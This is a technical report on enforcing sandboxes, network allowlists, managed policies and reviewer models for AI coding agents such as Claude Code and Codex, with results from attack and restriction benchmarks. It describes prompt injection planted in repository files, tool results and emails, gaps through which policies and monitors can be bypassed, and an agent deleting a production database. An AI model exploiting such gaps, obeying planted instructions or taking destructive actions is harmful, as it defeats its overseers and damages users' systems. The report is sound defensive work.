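GitLab considers the rules easy to get wrong and recommends testing them with a flow that prints evidence of whether they work. A useful test would request one permitted site and one blocked site, try to read the SSH folder, and print the results in the job log. The test has to use the same image and runner as real work, because both affect whether the sandbox starts.

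Two details could make such a test misleading. GitLab reads a project's settings only from its default branch, so a new rule does nothing until someone merges it. Commands in the project's setup script run before the sandbox starts, so a test there would run without the sandbox's restrictions.

An administrator can first check a custom image by opening a shell in it and running `srt ls`. If a required package is missing, the command fails and lists what the runtime needs.

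#### Custom images and setup scripts

A project with its own image or setup script controls which program runs as `srt`, so the 19.6 setting can't guarantee isolation there. A company that needs that guarantee should restrict who can change the image and the script.

The setup script also needs protection because it runs outside the sandbox with the access token of whoever started the flow, so a person who edits the script can affect what runs under a colleague's identity. GitLab recommends keeping the script short and requiring a security reviewer to approve changes to the configuration file. Packages the script installs also run their installation code outside the sandbox, even if the agent stays inside.

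For jobs that might run unprotected, GitLab recommends limiting network traffic with a firewall on the runner's host or a network policy on Kubernetes. These rules apply no matter which program the image contains. They don't replace the missing file limits, but a runner that the company discards after each job should hold much less worth stealing than a laptop.

### OpenAI's persistent agents

Some agents run unattended for days, responding to messages or events. One well-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to email, calendars and chat. The consultancy Thoughtworks restricted it on the company's managed computers. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* advises anyone experimenting with it to use a cloud virtual machine, a separate computer or at least a separate user account, and to assume that an attacker will eventually compromise that environment.

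OpenAI runs agents of this kind internally. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* describes how the company combines trusted control services, the Codex sandbox, automated review of actions, a separate identity for each agent, and monitoring. The control services stay outside the agent's working environment.

In guidance quoted by Octopus Deploy, OpenAI recommends that companies building their own agents use a similar split. The harness runs on trusted infrastructure, where it calls the model, handles approvals and keeps the logs. The sandbox holds the files and runs the commands. If a malicious package takes over the sandbox, it can damage the files there, but it has no direct way to approve its own actions or alter the logs. This is an advantage over wrapping a whole Claude Code session in one sandbox, where the harness and the agent's commands have the same limits.

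Customers can buy a version of this arrangement. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (September 2026) announced a service in which OpenAI runs the Codex harness and customers choose the agent's environment. Credentials stay in a separate vault. When the agent uses a remote MCP server, OpenAI makes the connection and supplies the credential. OpenAI also injects credentials into calls from its hosted sandboxes to approved sites.

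Running the agent in a separate environment doesn't remove the risk that comes with its job. For example, an agent that handles email has to read messages from strangers, use private information and send replies. In any environment that allows all three, an instruction planted in a message could make the agent leak private information. Thoughtworks argues that no sandbox removes this trade-off.

### When the change is worth making

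A separate environment is most useful for agents that work without supervision or read a lot of material from strangers, such as public bug reports. It also suits tasks that can start from a repository and end with a pull request, like updating dependencies or fixing a failing test. If the company already has hosted workspaces or runners, it can often move agents there with little disruption to developers' work.

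An operating-system sandbox on the laptop is a better fit than a separate environment when a developer works closely with the agent on unfinished code and needs a local debugger or a device plugged into the laptop. A company can keep these interactive sessions on laptops and send long unattended tasks to a runner, so it can start benefiting without first rebuilding every developer's setup.

In either case, the new environment needs narrower credentials than the laptop had. The agent that deleted PocketOS's production database needed only an access token and a connection to the cloud provider, so it could have done the same from a disposable container.

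## How is the layer installed and kept running without work for developers?

Most of the controls described so far depend on a setting or program on each developer's machine. A company with hundreds of developers can't expect all of them to install bubblewrap, trust a certificate and edit a settings file correctly. An administrator has to deploy the controls centrally and keep them working as the agents change.

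### Three ways to deliver a policy

Device-management software, such as Jamf or Microsoft Intune, can install the whole layer on a company's computers, including the sandbox's packages, the proxy's certificate, hook scripts and the agent's policy. An administrator can also copy a policy file into a system folder, which suits build runners and container images. Alternatively, the agent can download its policy when a developer signs in. This is the easiest of the three methods to set up, but it can't install packages or certificates.

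Claude Code supports all three, and Anthropic describes its downloaded policy as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a computer the company doesn't manage, a developer can bypass this policy without administrator rights. Claude Code also skips the download in legitimate sessions if the developer's environment points it at a custom gateway address or another cloud provider. A company that set up a model gateway this way has to deliver its policy by device management or file, or use Anthropic's own gateway, which sends settings itself. Sessions in Anthropic's cloud can't read a policy stored on a laptop, so device management and files don't reach them.

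Claude Code downloads the policy at startup, checks for changes every hour and keeps a copy. If the download fails, it uses the copy. On a machine with no copy, it normally shows a warning and runs without the downloaded policy. An administrator can set `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` to make Claude Code exit instead, but then nobody can start it when Anthropic's settings service is unreachable. If the administrator delivers that setting through device management, it applies from the first launch.

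If a company's machines need a proxy to reach Anthropic, the proxy's address has to come from device management, a file or the developer's own settings, not from the downloaded policy. Claude Code needs the proxy to download the policy, and for safety it ignores a saved proxy or certificate setting until the server has confirmed it.

### Claude Code's managed settings

This policy turns on the command sandbox, limits its network access to two Python package sites and hides two folders of credentials:

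```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "network": {
      "allowManagedDomainsOnly": true,
      "allowedDomains": ["pypi.org", "files.pythonhosted.org"]
    },
    "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["~/.ssh", "~/.aws"] }
  }
}
```

With `failIfUnavailable`, Claude Code won't start if the sandbox can't start. The next line stops the model from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox. Sending this file to every laptop would lock out developers on native Windows, where the sandbox doesn't work, so Anthropic suggests sending it only to Macs and Linux machines.

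Developers can't change a managed on-off setting, but they can usually add entries to a managed list. The `allowManagedDomainsOnly` setting prevents this for domains, and similar locks exist for readable folders, permission rules and MCP servers. According to Anthropic's sandbox guide, there is no such lock for `excludedCommands`, the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, so a developer can exempt a command even under a strict policy. Developers with administrator rights on their own machine can also edit the policy, although device management can restore it on a schedule.

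An administrator can also weaken the policy by accident. By default, Claude Code uses only the highest-ranked source that contains a policy setting. The downloaded policy outranks device management, which outranks the policy file on the laptop. If someone adds one harmless setting in Anthropic's web console, Claude Code stops applying most of a long policy file. According to Anthropic, Claude Code shows no warning when this happens, though the `/status` command lists the source in use and any that were skipped. Since version 2.1.242, an administrator can have Claude Code combine the sources instead.

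Errors in the policy file can block developers or remove protections. Malformed JSON stops Claude Code from starting, so one misplaced comma could halt work for everyone who receives the file. If Claude Code lacks permission to read the file, sessions start without that policy. Claude Code treats an invalid value for most sandbox switches as the strictest option, but it ignores an invalid `failIfUnavailable`, which makes the sandbox optional again. Anthropic recommends checking a new policy with `/status` on one machine before sending it to the rest.

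### Codex's requirements file

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. Codex reapplies the defaults at the next launch. A security limit therefore belongs in the requirements file:

```toml
allowed_approval_policies = ["on-request"]
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]

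[permissions.filesystem]
deny_read = ["~/.ssh", "/**/*.env"]

[rules]
prefix_rules = [
  { pattern = [{ token = "git" }, { token = "push" }],
    decision = "prompt",
    justification = "A person should approve each push." },
]
```

The second line rules out Codex's full-access mode. If a developer asks for a forbidden mode, Codex switches to a permitted one and explains why. Command rules in this file can forbid a command or require approval for it, but they can't allow one. On native Windows, the `deny_read` rule covers Codex's own file tools but not the shell commands it starts, so the rule doesn't stop those commands from reading an SSH key.

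Codex reads requirements from OpenAI's cloud, Mac device management and a system file, in that order. Unlike Claude Code, it combines them setting by setting, so a lower source can fill in whatever a higher one leaves out. As of June 2026, OpenAI's guide said that if the cloud download failed and there was no valid saved copy, Codex continued without the cloud requirements. A company can avoid depending on the download by putting its essential limits in the system file as well.

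### How OpenAI runs Codex

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026) is the most detailed public account of such a deployment. OpenAI requires its staff to use either the read-only sandbox or the one that allows writing in the workspace. It also makes each developer's `~/development` folder writable, which avoids many prompts but probably lets an agent working on one project change another.

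The network policy allows expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval when a command needs an unfamiliar domain. The published example allows Microsoft's login service, OpenAI's domains and connections to local servers, and blocks the text-sharing site Pastebin. Web searches use OpenAI's stored index instead of fetching live pages.

Codex keeps its login credentials, including those for MCP servers, in the operating system's password store. Staff must sign in through ChatGPT to the company's workspace, so the workspace's policies and logs cover their sessions.

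Command rules let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval. OpenAI's examples are viewing pull requests with `gh` and inspecting Kubernetes with `kubectl get`, `describe` and `logs`. Other rules block dangerous commands or require approval. A second model reviews most remaining requests to leave the sandbox.

OpenAI delivers these settings through the cloud, Mac device management and local requirements files. It uses device management and the local files to test different settings on particular teams. The same policy covers the command line, the desktop app and the editor extension. OpenAI's account is a useful template, but it gives no figures for failed tasks, support requests or prevented incidents, so it doesn't show how well the settings work. OpenAI also sells the product that the account describes.

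### A second model at the sandbox boundary

With automatic review, Codex sends requests to leave the sandbox to a separate reviewer model instead of the developer. This doesn't give the agent any new permissions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer receives the proposed action and a condensed transcript, including the user's messages and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. If the reviewer refuses a request, it returns a reason and an instruction to find a safer method or ask the user. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the turn.

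In the sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped for a person after the other three. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that interruptions fell roughly 200-fold.

The safety figures come from artificial test cases because real dangerous requests are rare. The reviewer refused 99.3% of prompt-injection attempts to run remote code, reveal secrets or upload data, and 90.3% of cases where the agent went further than the user wanted. The second figure matters more for everyday use because well-meant mistakes cause most of the reported damage. The reviewer also doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, such as deleting the wrong source file.

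A developer who disagrees with a refusal can type `/approve` and select the action. This allows one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer can still refuse if company policy forbids it. If harmless requests keep reaching the reviewer, OpenAI advises changing the sandbox, for example by adding one writable folder or a narrow rule for `cargo test`.

### Logs that connect a request to its effects

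Ordinary security logs record that a process started or a connection failed, but not what the developer asked the agent to do. Codex and Claude Code can export records through OpenTelemetry, a format that most monitoring systems accept. Codex's records include prompts, approval decisions, tool results, MCP use and the network proxy's decisions. If Codex ran the test script that uploads a log file, an investigator could find the developer's request, the command and the refused connection in one place. The records wouldn't show which file the script had tried to send.

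At OpenAI, when endpoint-security software raises an alert about Codex, another AI agent checks these records and passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the event was normal behaviour, an honest mistake or something more serious. OpenAI also uses the logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts, and where the rollout needs adjusting.

OpenAI's example records the text of prompts, but its guide for customers recommends leaving prompts out unless company policy explicitly allows storing them. Without the text, an investigator can still reconstruct what the agent did but has much less evidence of why.

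Claude Code gives hooks a prompt identifier and attaches the same identifier to every event the prompt causes, according to *Claude Code* by the monitoring company Last9. Anthropic notes that with tracing turned on, Claude Code also passes an identifier to each shell command. If a test runner produces its own OpenTelemetry records, they then appear under the tool call that started it. Most scripts don't produce these records, so monitoring them still requires kernel or proxy logs.

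Codex ignores telemetry settings in a project's own configuration file, just as it ignores a gateway address there, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

### Rolling it out

A company that turns on an allowlist for everyone on the first day will block sites it didn't know its developers needed. If it records traffic first, without blocking any, it can find most of those sites before anyone's work fails.

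| Step | What to measure | What justifies moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the agents in use | Agents, versions and accounts on each machine; traffic to model providers from machines with no registered agent | Every agent has an owner, and repeat searches find few new ones |
| 2. Record traffic without adding blocks | Domains contacted by each agent and team; share of machines sending logs | Another week adds few new domains, and the records cover a release |
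| 3. Build the allowlist | Share of a later week's connections that the list would refuse | Administrators can explain the remaining refusals |
| 4. Test on a few teams | Failed tasks, exception requests and overrides per developer; machines where the control is active | Support staff could handle the same rate across the company |
| 5. Enforce in stages | The same figures for each new group | The rate of failures stays near the pilot's |
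| 6. Keep an exception route open | Time to an answer; repeated requests; expired exceptions | This step continues |

The recording step shouldn't remove protection that developers already have. Codex blocks network access by default, so a company can keep that setting and use the logged approval requests as its record. For Claude Code, an administrator can route network traffic from sandboxed commands through the company's own proxy, which can log connections without blocking them.

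Someone still has to review the recorded sites before they are added to the allowlist. A site may appear because an agent uploaded a report somewhere unsuitable, and allowing it would let agents keep uploading there. It also helps to build the list from the first weeks of traffic and test it on a later week, because a list tested on the traffic it came from looks better than it is.

For the pilot, device management can send a different policy to each group of machines. This is safer than relying on the policy Claude Code downloads, because Anthropic's guides contradict each other on whether that policy can vary by group. The pilot should include each operating system and at least one team that uses private packages.

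Developers need a working way to request exceptions before the layer starts blocking anything. When restrictions frustrate developers, some turn them off or write very broad rules, as OpenAI found with its own staff. A good request form needs only the blocked site, the task and the project. An administrator can then grant the narrowest exception that solves the problem, with an expiry date.

Claude Code combines all the policy files in a `managed-settings.d` folder, so a support team can add domains in `30-exceptions.json` without editing the main policy. The exceptions file still needs review, because a later file can also replace an earlier on-off setting. In Codex, a host-specific entry can allow writing to the workspace on build machines while laptops stay read-only, although OpenAI warns that a matching host name doesn't prove a machine's identity.

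### An invented company of 500 developers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company has 280 developers who mainly use Claude Code, 160 who use Codex and 60 who use Cursor. It manages their laptops and already sends their web traffic through a company proxy.

The inventory lists 35 unregistered agents. Twenty-nine are copies of the same three products running on personal accounts, and the company moves them to its own accounts. The other six are copies of a fourth product, which the company removes.

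Over the next two weeks, commands run by Claude Code and Codex contact 900 domains, but 70 of them account for 97% of connections. Administrators reject nine of the 70, including two file-sharing sites, and add 14 that are rarely used but necessary. Enforcing the resulting list of 75 domains would have blocked 2% of the third week's connections. Half of those go to one supplier's download site, so the administrators add it to the list.

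Cursor is harder because the company proxy's records mix the agent's traffic with the developer's browsing. The same rule would apply to both, so the company can't use the short allowlist for Cursor. Instead, it blocks a list of risky sites for everyone and accepts weaker protection for Cursor until it can move the Cursor projects into containers with their own network exit.

Three teams with 45 developers then test the policy.

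| Pilot week | Legitimate tasks blocked | Same rate across 500 developers | Support time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 300 | 75 hours |
| 2 | 9 | 100 | 25 hours |
| 4 | 2 | 22 | 5.5 hours |

In the first week, certificates cause 12 failures, the private package registry eight, local servers four and missing domains three. The company fixes the most common causes and waits to enforce the policy until the fourth week, when its support team can handle the expected workload. But two failures among 45 people is a very small sample, and the true rate could be several times higher, so the company enforces the policy for 100 developers first, then 250, then everyone.

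After the last stage, 480 of the 500 machines report that the policy is active. The other 20 are 11 Windows laptops without a working sandbox, 6 machines still running sessions opened before the change, and 3 with a broken installation. A company would miss all 20 if it counted only the policies it had sent out.

### What breaks

Certificates are likely to cause trouble early if the proxy decrypts traffic. Device management can set the variables that make tools trust the proxy, but the company still has to test every language it uses during the pilot.

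**Private registries and local servers** can fail in Codex because its network proxy, when on, blocks addresses on the same machine or the company's internal network by default. According to OpenAI, this happens even if the registry's name is on the allowlist. An administrator can allow `localhost` for a development server. A private registry with an internal address generally needs the broader `allow_local_binding` setting, which also removes this protection for other internal addresses. OpenAI turns that setting on for its own staff.

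**Agent updates** can break a working policy. In February 2026, GitHub changed which servers its Copilot coding agent contacts, based on the user's subscription. It gave affected customers two weeks' notice (*Network configuration changes for Copilot coding agent now in effect*, 2026). The change affected only teams using their own runners or larger runners with private Azure networking, which are the teams most likely to have strict network rules.

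Updates can change the policy format too. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes newer permission profiles that don't combine with the older sandbox settings. It advises companies with mixed versions to keep the old limit on sandbox modes until every machine runs Codex 0.138.0 or later. Claude Code can block startup below a minimum version, but this doesn't end open sessions. Updating the pilot teams first would catch many of these problems.

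**Unregistered agents** aren't covered by these policies, because the managed settings for Claude Code and Codex each apply only to that product. Automated build jobs are easy to overlook. A job that uses an API key from Anthropic's developer console belongs to a separate organisation and doesn't receive the company's downloaded policy. On Windows laptops, Anthropic warns that security software on the Windows side can't observe processes inside WSL2. Claude Code inside WSL2 also ignores the Windows policy unless an administrator turns on inheritance. A network rule that blocks direct connections to model providers reveals some unregistered agents, because they stop working and their owners ask for help.

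Upkeep therefore needs a named owner and a regular schedule. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise admin quickstart* recommends repeatedly reviewing who has access, which groups exist and which connections are enabled. Group policies need particular care because, in OpenAI's newer console, a policy marked "Stops after match" makes Codex skip every policy below it, including the company's baseline. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* tells administrators to preview the result for an affected user before saving.

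### What developers will still notice

Developers can keep typing `claude` and `codex`, but they will notice some changes however well the company prepares. Those who used full access will lose it, and personal accounts may stop working. Some developers will have to restart a session that has been open for weeks. Now and then a command will fail because it needs access to a new site or folder.

Claude Code also shows developers a dialog when a downloaded policy contains a hook, a proxy address or certain sandbox settings. If they reject it, Claude Code exits. The dialog returns when those settings change, so a company that adjusts its hooks every week will interrupt its developers each time. Anthropic describes this dialog only for downloaded policies, which is another reason to deliver hooks and proxy settings through device management.

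If the company stores prompts, developers should know before the recording step begins, so that they can keep private information out of them.

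## How much protection does enforcement give, and what does it cost?

A company that installs a policy on every machine may still not know how many attacks the policy stops or how much work it disrupts. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure parts of this. HarnessSecurity-Bench, published in October, exposes agents to attacks with a harness's security settings on and off. Boundary-Bench, published in August, measures how many tasks agents still complete under strict limits and how much they spend, but doesn't include attacks.

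### Attacks with security settings on and off

Toyoda and colleagues' guardscope runs showed which actions a control can check, but not whether checking them prevents harm. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm directly in tests of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Qwen Code and gptme, an open-source harness.

The researchers prepared 23 coding tasks and planted misleading or malicious material in each one. Depending on the task, they put it in repository files, instructions for the agent, tool descriptions and results, stored records, or outside services and dependencies. The user's request was always legitimate, and the agent could fulfil it without doing anything harmful.

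Each task had two sets of automatic checks, one for whether the agent had done the requested work and one for whether the attack had taken effect, for example by changing a protected file. The researchers changed one setting at a time and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 2,500 runs, all using the model GLM-5.2.

The table shows the share of checks that were positive, so lower is better for harmful effects and higher is better for completed work. It includes only harnesses tested with the setting both on and off.

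| Setting | Harmful effects, off | Harmful effects, on | Work completed, off | Work completed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Limits on MCP tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
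| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Filter for injected instructions (gptme only) | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |
| Automatic approval of every action | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |

Network isolation almost eliminated the harmful effects, but it also stopped a lot of legitimate work. Both tasks used to test it needed a connection, one of them to download packages. Of the 180 checks that depended on the network, agents passed 163 without isolation and 2 with it. Their results on local code hardly changed. A company would normally allowlist its package registry, so it would probably lose less work, but it would also be more exposed to attacks through the registry.

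Read-only mode caused agents to fail even more tasks because they couldn't save changes, which most of the tasks' checks required. The attacks in those tasks rarely worked even without read-only mode, so it could prevent few successful attacks.

Some protection did not reduce the work agents completed. The list of forbidden commands slightly increased completed work because it kept several attacks from spoiling the agent's report with secret material. The table shows less completed work when the project is treated as untrusted, but only because Gemini CLI refused to start in such projects. The other four harnesses completed all the work, and their harmful effects fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

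Turning on automatic approval removes a protection. When it was off, a second model reviewed each permission request in place of a person. This reviewer prevented many attacks but also refused legitimate work. In Qwen Code, it stopped every harmful effect but halved the amount of work completed. In Codex, 81.7% of the harmful effects still occurred. The results probably differ because the two harnesses send different actions for review.

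### The same setting in different harnesses

Results differed widely between products. Limits on file paths reduced harmful effects by about half overall, but no single harness had a result near that average.

| Harness | Harmful effects without path limits, of 40 | With path limits, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 40 | 0 |
| gptme | 36 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen Code | 37 | 36 |

Zhu and colleagues tested an operating-system limit directly by comparing Codex's workspace-only sandbox with full access, and the sandbox stopped every attack on files outside the workspace. Because "path limits" can also mean rules that a harness checks itself, the results for Claude Code show that a company can't judge a control by its name on a feature list, but they don't show that Claude Code's command sandbox would fail.

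The protection from lists of permitted commands varied almost as much between agents. With the list on, harmful effects fell to 18% in Qwen Code and 23% in Claude Code but stayed at 80% in Codex and 95% in gptme. Some attacks still succeeded because a permitted command could do the same thing as a forbidden one.

Many companies may not have these protections turned on. In a wider survey of 40 harnesses, the researchers looked for ten security mechanisms and confirmed 205 cases where a harness had one. In 109 of those cases, the mechanism was off by default. For closed-source products such as Cursor, public material left more than half the questions unanswered.

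The results are good evidence that a setting can matter, but not of how the settings rank, because each one was tested against different attacks on only two to four tasks. All the results come from one model, and fewer of the attacks might succeed against another. Every run contained an attack, so the percentages don't predict how often a company will be harmed. The tests covered only the harnesses' own settings, not separate products such as gateways and company-wide proxies.

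Any sandbox can also have its own flaws. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that established isolation software held up well, while a component Anthropic had built itself failed.

There is less evidence from real work, and most of it concerns automated review. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also doesn't separate sessions with a sandbox from those without one, a distinction that a company choosing between controls would need.

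### Boundary-Bench's three levels of restriction

*Permission Denied* tested how limits affect agents' work by running 12 pairs of model and harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public command-line benchmark. The tasks include compiling programs, repairing repositories and setting up servers. Each pair attempted every task three times at each of three levels of restriction, for a total of 9,612 runs.

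| Level | Account | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Root, the Linux administrator account | Writable | Open |
| No root | An ordinary user who can't become root | Writable where that user has permission | Open |
| Strict | The same, with further privileges removed | Read-only outside the workspace and a few temporary and cache folders | Allowlist of 205 domains |

The strict level combines common company restrictions with controls from NIST, the US standards agency. The benchmark checked before each run that the limits were active. If one wasn't, the researchers discarded the attempt and started again in a new sandbox, so that an inactive limit couldn't inflate an agent's results.

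Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so an agent discovered one only when a command failed with an ordinary error, such as "permission denied" or a 403 response from the proxy.

### What the strict level cost each pair

Every pair solved fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strict level. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3%.

| Model and harness | Tasks solved, open to strict | Cost of all 89 tasks | Cost per solved task |
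|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% to 74.2% | $45.59 to $58.88 (+29%) | $0.61 to $0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 79.0% to 63.3% | $24.60 to $30.27 (+23%) | $0.35 to $0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% to 53.9% | $13.28 to $15.41 (+16%) | $0.21 to $0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% to 55.1% | $113.89 to $138.21 (+21%) | $1.74 to $2.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 74.9% to 63.3% | $123.44 to $164.23 (+33%) | $1.85 to $2.92 |
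| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 79.0% to 67.8% | $316.44 to $375.30 (+19%) | $4.50 to $6.22 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% to 65.2% | $215.26 to $290.11 (+35%) | $3.12 to $5.00 |
| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3% to 54.7% | $24.93 to $36.62 (+47%) | $0.39 to $0.75 |
| GLM-5.2, Terminus-2 | 73.4% to 55.8% | $30.12 to $39.40 (+31%) | $0.46 to $0.79 |
| Qwen3.7 Max, Terminus-2 | 56.9% to 40.4% | $19.82 to $26.63 (+34%) | $0.39 to $0.74 |
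| MiniMax M3, Terminus-2 | 59.6% to 44.2% | $19.34 to $26.26 (+36%) | $0.36 to $0.67 |
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% to 74.9% | $46.20 to $123.49 (+167%) | $0.63 to $1.85 |

The last column is a calculation from the published figures. It divides the cost of one pass through the benchmark by the number of tasks solved, because a company pays for failed attempts too:

```text
Cost per solved task = total cost / (89 x success rate)

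Grok 4.5, open:        $46.20  / (89 x 0.820) = $0.63
Grok 4.5, strict:      $123.49 / (89 x 0.749) = $1.85
GPT-5.6 Luna, open:    $13.28  / (89 x 0.719) = $0.21
GPT-5.6 Luna, strict:  $15.41  / (89 x 0.539) = $0.32
```

The total bill can be misleading. Luna's spending rose by 16%, the smallest increase, but it solved so many fewer tasks that its cost per solved task rose by about 55%. It was still the cheapest per solved task. However, it failed almost half the tasks under the strict level, and the cost per solved task leaves out the time a developer would need to finish them.

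Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost per solved task nearly tripled. About $48 of its $123 went on seven of the 89 tasks that the strict level makes impossible. Six of them require the agent to write to a read-only location, and the seventh needs a file from a site outside the allowlist. On the other 82 tasks, Grok's cost per success still rose from about $0.67 to $1.16. A spending limit per task would have prevented much of the waste.

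The researchers also swapped harnesses between Luna and Grok 4.5 to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Both models solved fewer tasks with the other's harness at every level. Grok's total cost still doubled under the strict level when it ran in Codex, so Grok Build isn't the only cause of the increase.

### Why agents failed more often

The full results slightly overstate the drop in task success. Besides the seven impossible tasks, five others had automatic checks that were too narrow. In one, agents had built the required program correctly in the workspace, but the check searched only a system folder they couldn't write to. With those checks corrected and the impossible tasks removed, enforcement lowered average success by 7.4 points.

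| Outcome on the 82 solvable tasks | Open | No root | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing root access alone accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. On a company's own laptops, an agent normally runs under the developer's account and not as root, so a company comparing them with the benchmark already has that part of the loss. The remaining limits on files, network access and privileges took away only another 1.8 points, but they raised costs considerably.

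Agents rarely gave up. About 59% of the additional failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. The pairs that used Terminus-2 accounted for most of the extra timeouts, while those with Codex mostly finished on time with a wrong answer. In one statistics task, for example, agents installed the necessary software in their own workspace and nearly always calculated the right values, but they failed because they left the software where only their own script could find it, so a second program couldn't use it.

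The losses were concentrated on tasks whose usual solution breaks the rules. The researchers ran the benchmark's own solution to each task under the strict level. It worked unchanged for 50 tasks and failed for 32, for which they wrote new solutions that complied. Agents' success rate fell from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks and from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32, where the average cost also rose to about 2.6 times its original level.

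Agents spent most of that money working around the limits. The researchers ran Luna 100 times on each of two affected tasks, both with and without the strict limits. With the limits, its success rate stayed at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other, and the typical cost roughly tripled on both. In almost every case, the extra spending came from the agent rebuilding its tools from source code or searching for substitute data because it couldn't use the normal installation method.

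A company can use this pattern to predict its own costs before any agent runs, by running its existing setup and build scripts under the proposed policy and noting which fail. Installing the missing tools in advance, or providing an internal package registry, should then reduce both spending and task failures.

### Repeated attempts and unexplained refusals

About a third of the strict runs with complete records contained at least one refused action. Network refusals made up 90.5% of all refusals, mainly because agents and their tools kept trying after a refusal. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refusals, compared with 1.4 for runs that hit the privilege limit. The researchers estimate that 62% of the network refusals were repeat requests to a site the proxy had already blocked. Some of these repeats were probably automatic, because package installers often retry failed downloads.

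The proxy gave no reasons for its refusals, which may have made this worse. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) describes a similar problem when Cursor added its own sandbox. Agents repeated the same failing command without asking for the access they needed. Cursor then changed its harness to tell the model which limit had caused the failure and sometimes suggest asking for permission. Haugland reports that agents recovered much better and that results on Cursor's internal benchmark improved significantly, but gives no figures. Refusals with reasons also worked better in ActPlane's tests, so a company could probably reduce the drawbacks seen in Boundary-Bench by telling its agents about the limits.

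### How far Boundary-Bench's results apply

Boundary-Bench probably overstates how much enforcement would hinder agents in a well-run deployment. Its agents started in containers that often lacked the tools they needed, while a developer's laptop usually has them already. The agents also had no way to ask for an exception. In a company, a developer or administrator could approve a blocked site, though doing so would interrupt them.

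Enforcement causes other problems that the benchmark doesn't measure. The benchmark's public tasks can't reproduce the private registries and company certificates that cause trouble in real rollouts. Isolation can also interfere with a company's other security tools. Anthropic says that customers' endpoint-security software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine used by Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

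All the evidence comes from a single benchmark with three attempts per task, so small differences mean little. Four pairs solved slightly more tasks at the strict level than when only root access was removed, probably by chance. The row for Claude Fable 5 partly reflects Claude Opus 4.8, because safety filters redirected about 30% of requests to that model. Newer models may also perform better under restrictions.

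Boundary-Bench doesn't measure security, which is the largest gap. The strict level lets agents read every file their account can read, and its allowlist includes GitHub and all of Amazon's cloud domains, so an agent could still leak a secret through a permitted site. A policy that hindered agents less might protect a company better. The two benchmarks also can't be combined to calculate how much enforcement hinders agents for each attack it prevents, because they used different tasks and limits.

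The controls themselves need little computing time. ActPlane, for example, added about 2% to an agent session. Most of the overhead in Boundary-Bench came from how the model responded after a control refused an action.

### What 84% fewer prompts means

Despite these losses, a sandbox can save developers from having to approve routine commands. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

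Taken at face value, the 84% reduction means that a developer who used to receive 100 prompts would now receive 16. The announcement omits how many people took part, how long the comparison lasted and whether they did similar work before and after. It also gives no figures for completed tasks, broken builds, developers' time or prevented harm. If each prompt took ten seconds, removing 84 of them would save 14 minutes, and a single failed build could easily take longer than that to fix.

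The comparison is also becoming outdated because its baseline is manual approval. Claude Code now uses automated review by default on several plans, and that removes most prompts too. A company already using automated review shouldn't expect a sandbox to cut prompts by another 84%, but it would gain a hard limit that doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgement.

Haugland reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones and says this saves users "hours" of review, but doesn't explain how Cursor measured the time. The 40% figure is lower than Anthropic's, but the two aren't directly comparable because Anthropic counted permission prompts and Cursor counted how often agents stopped.

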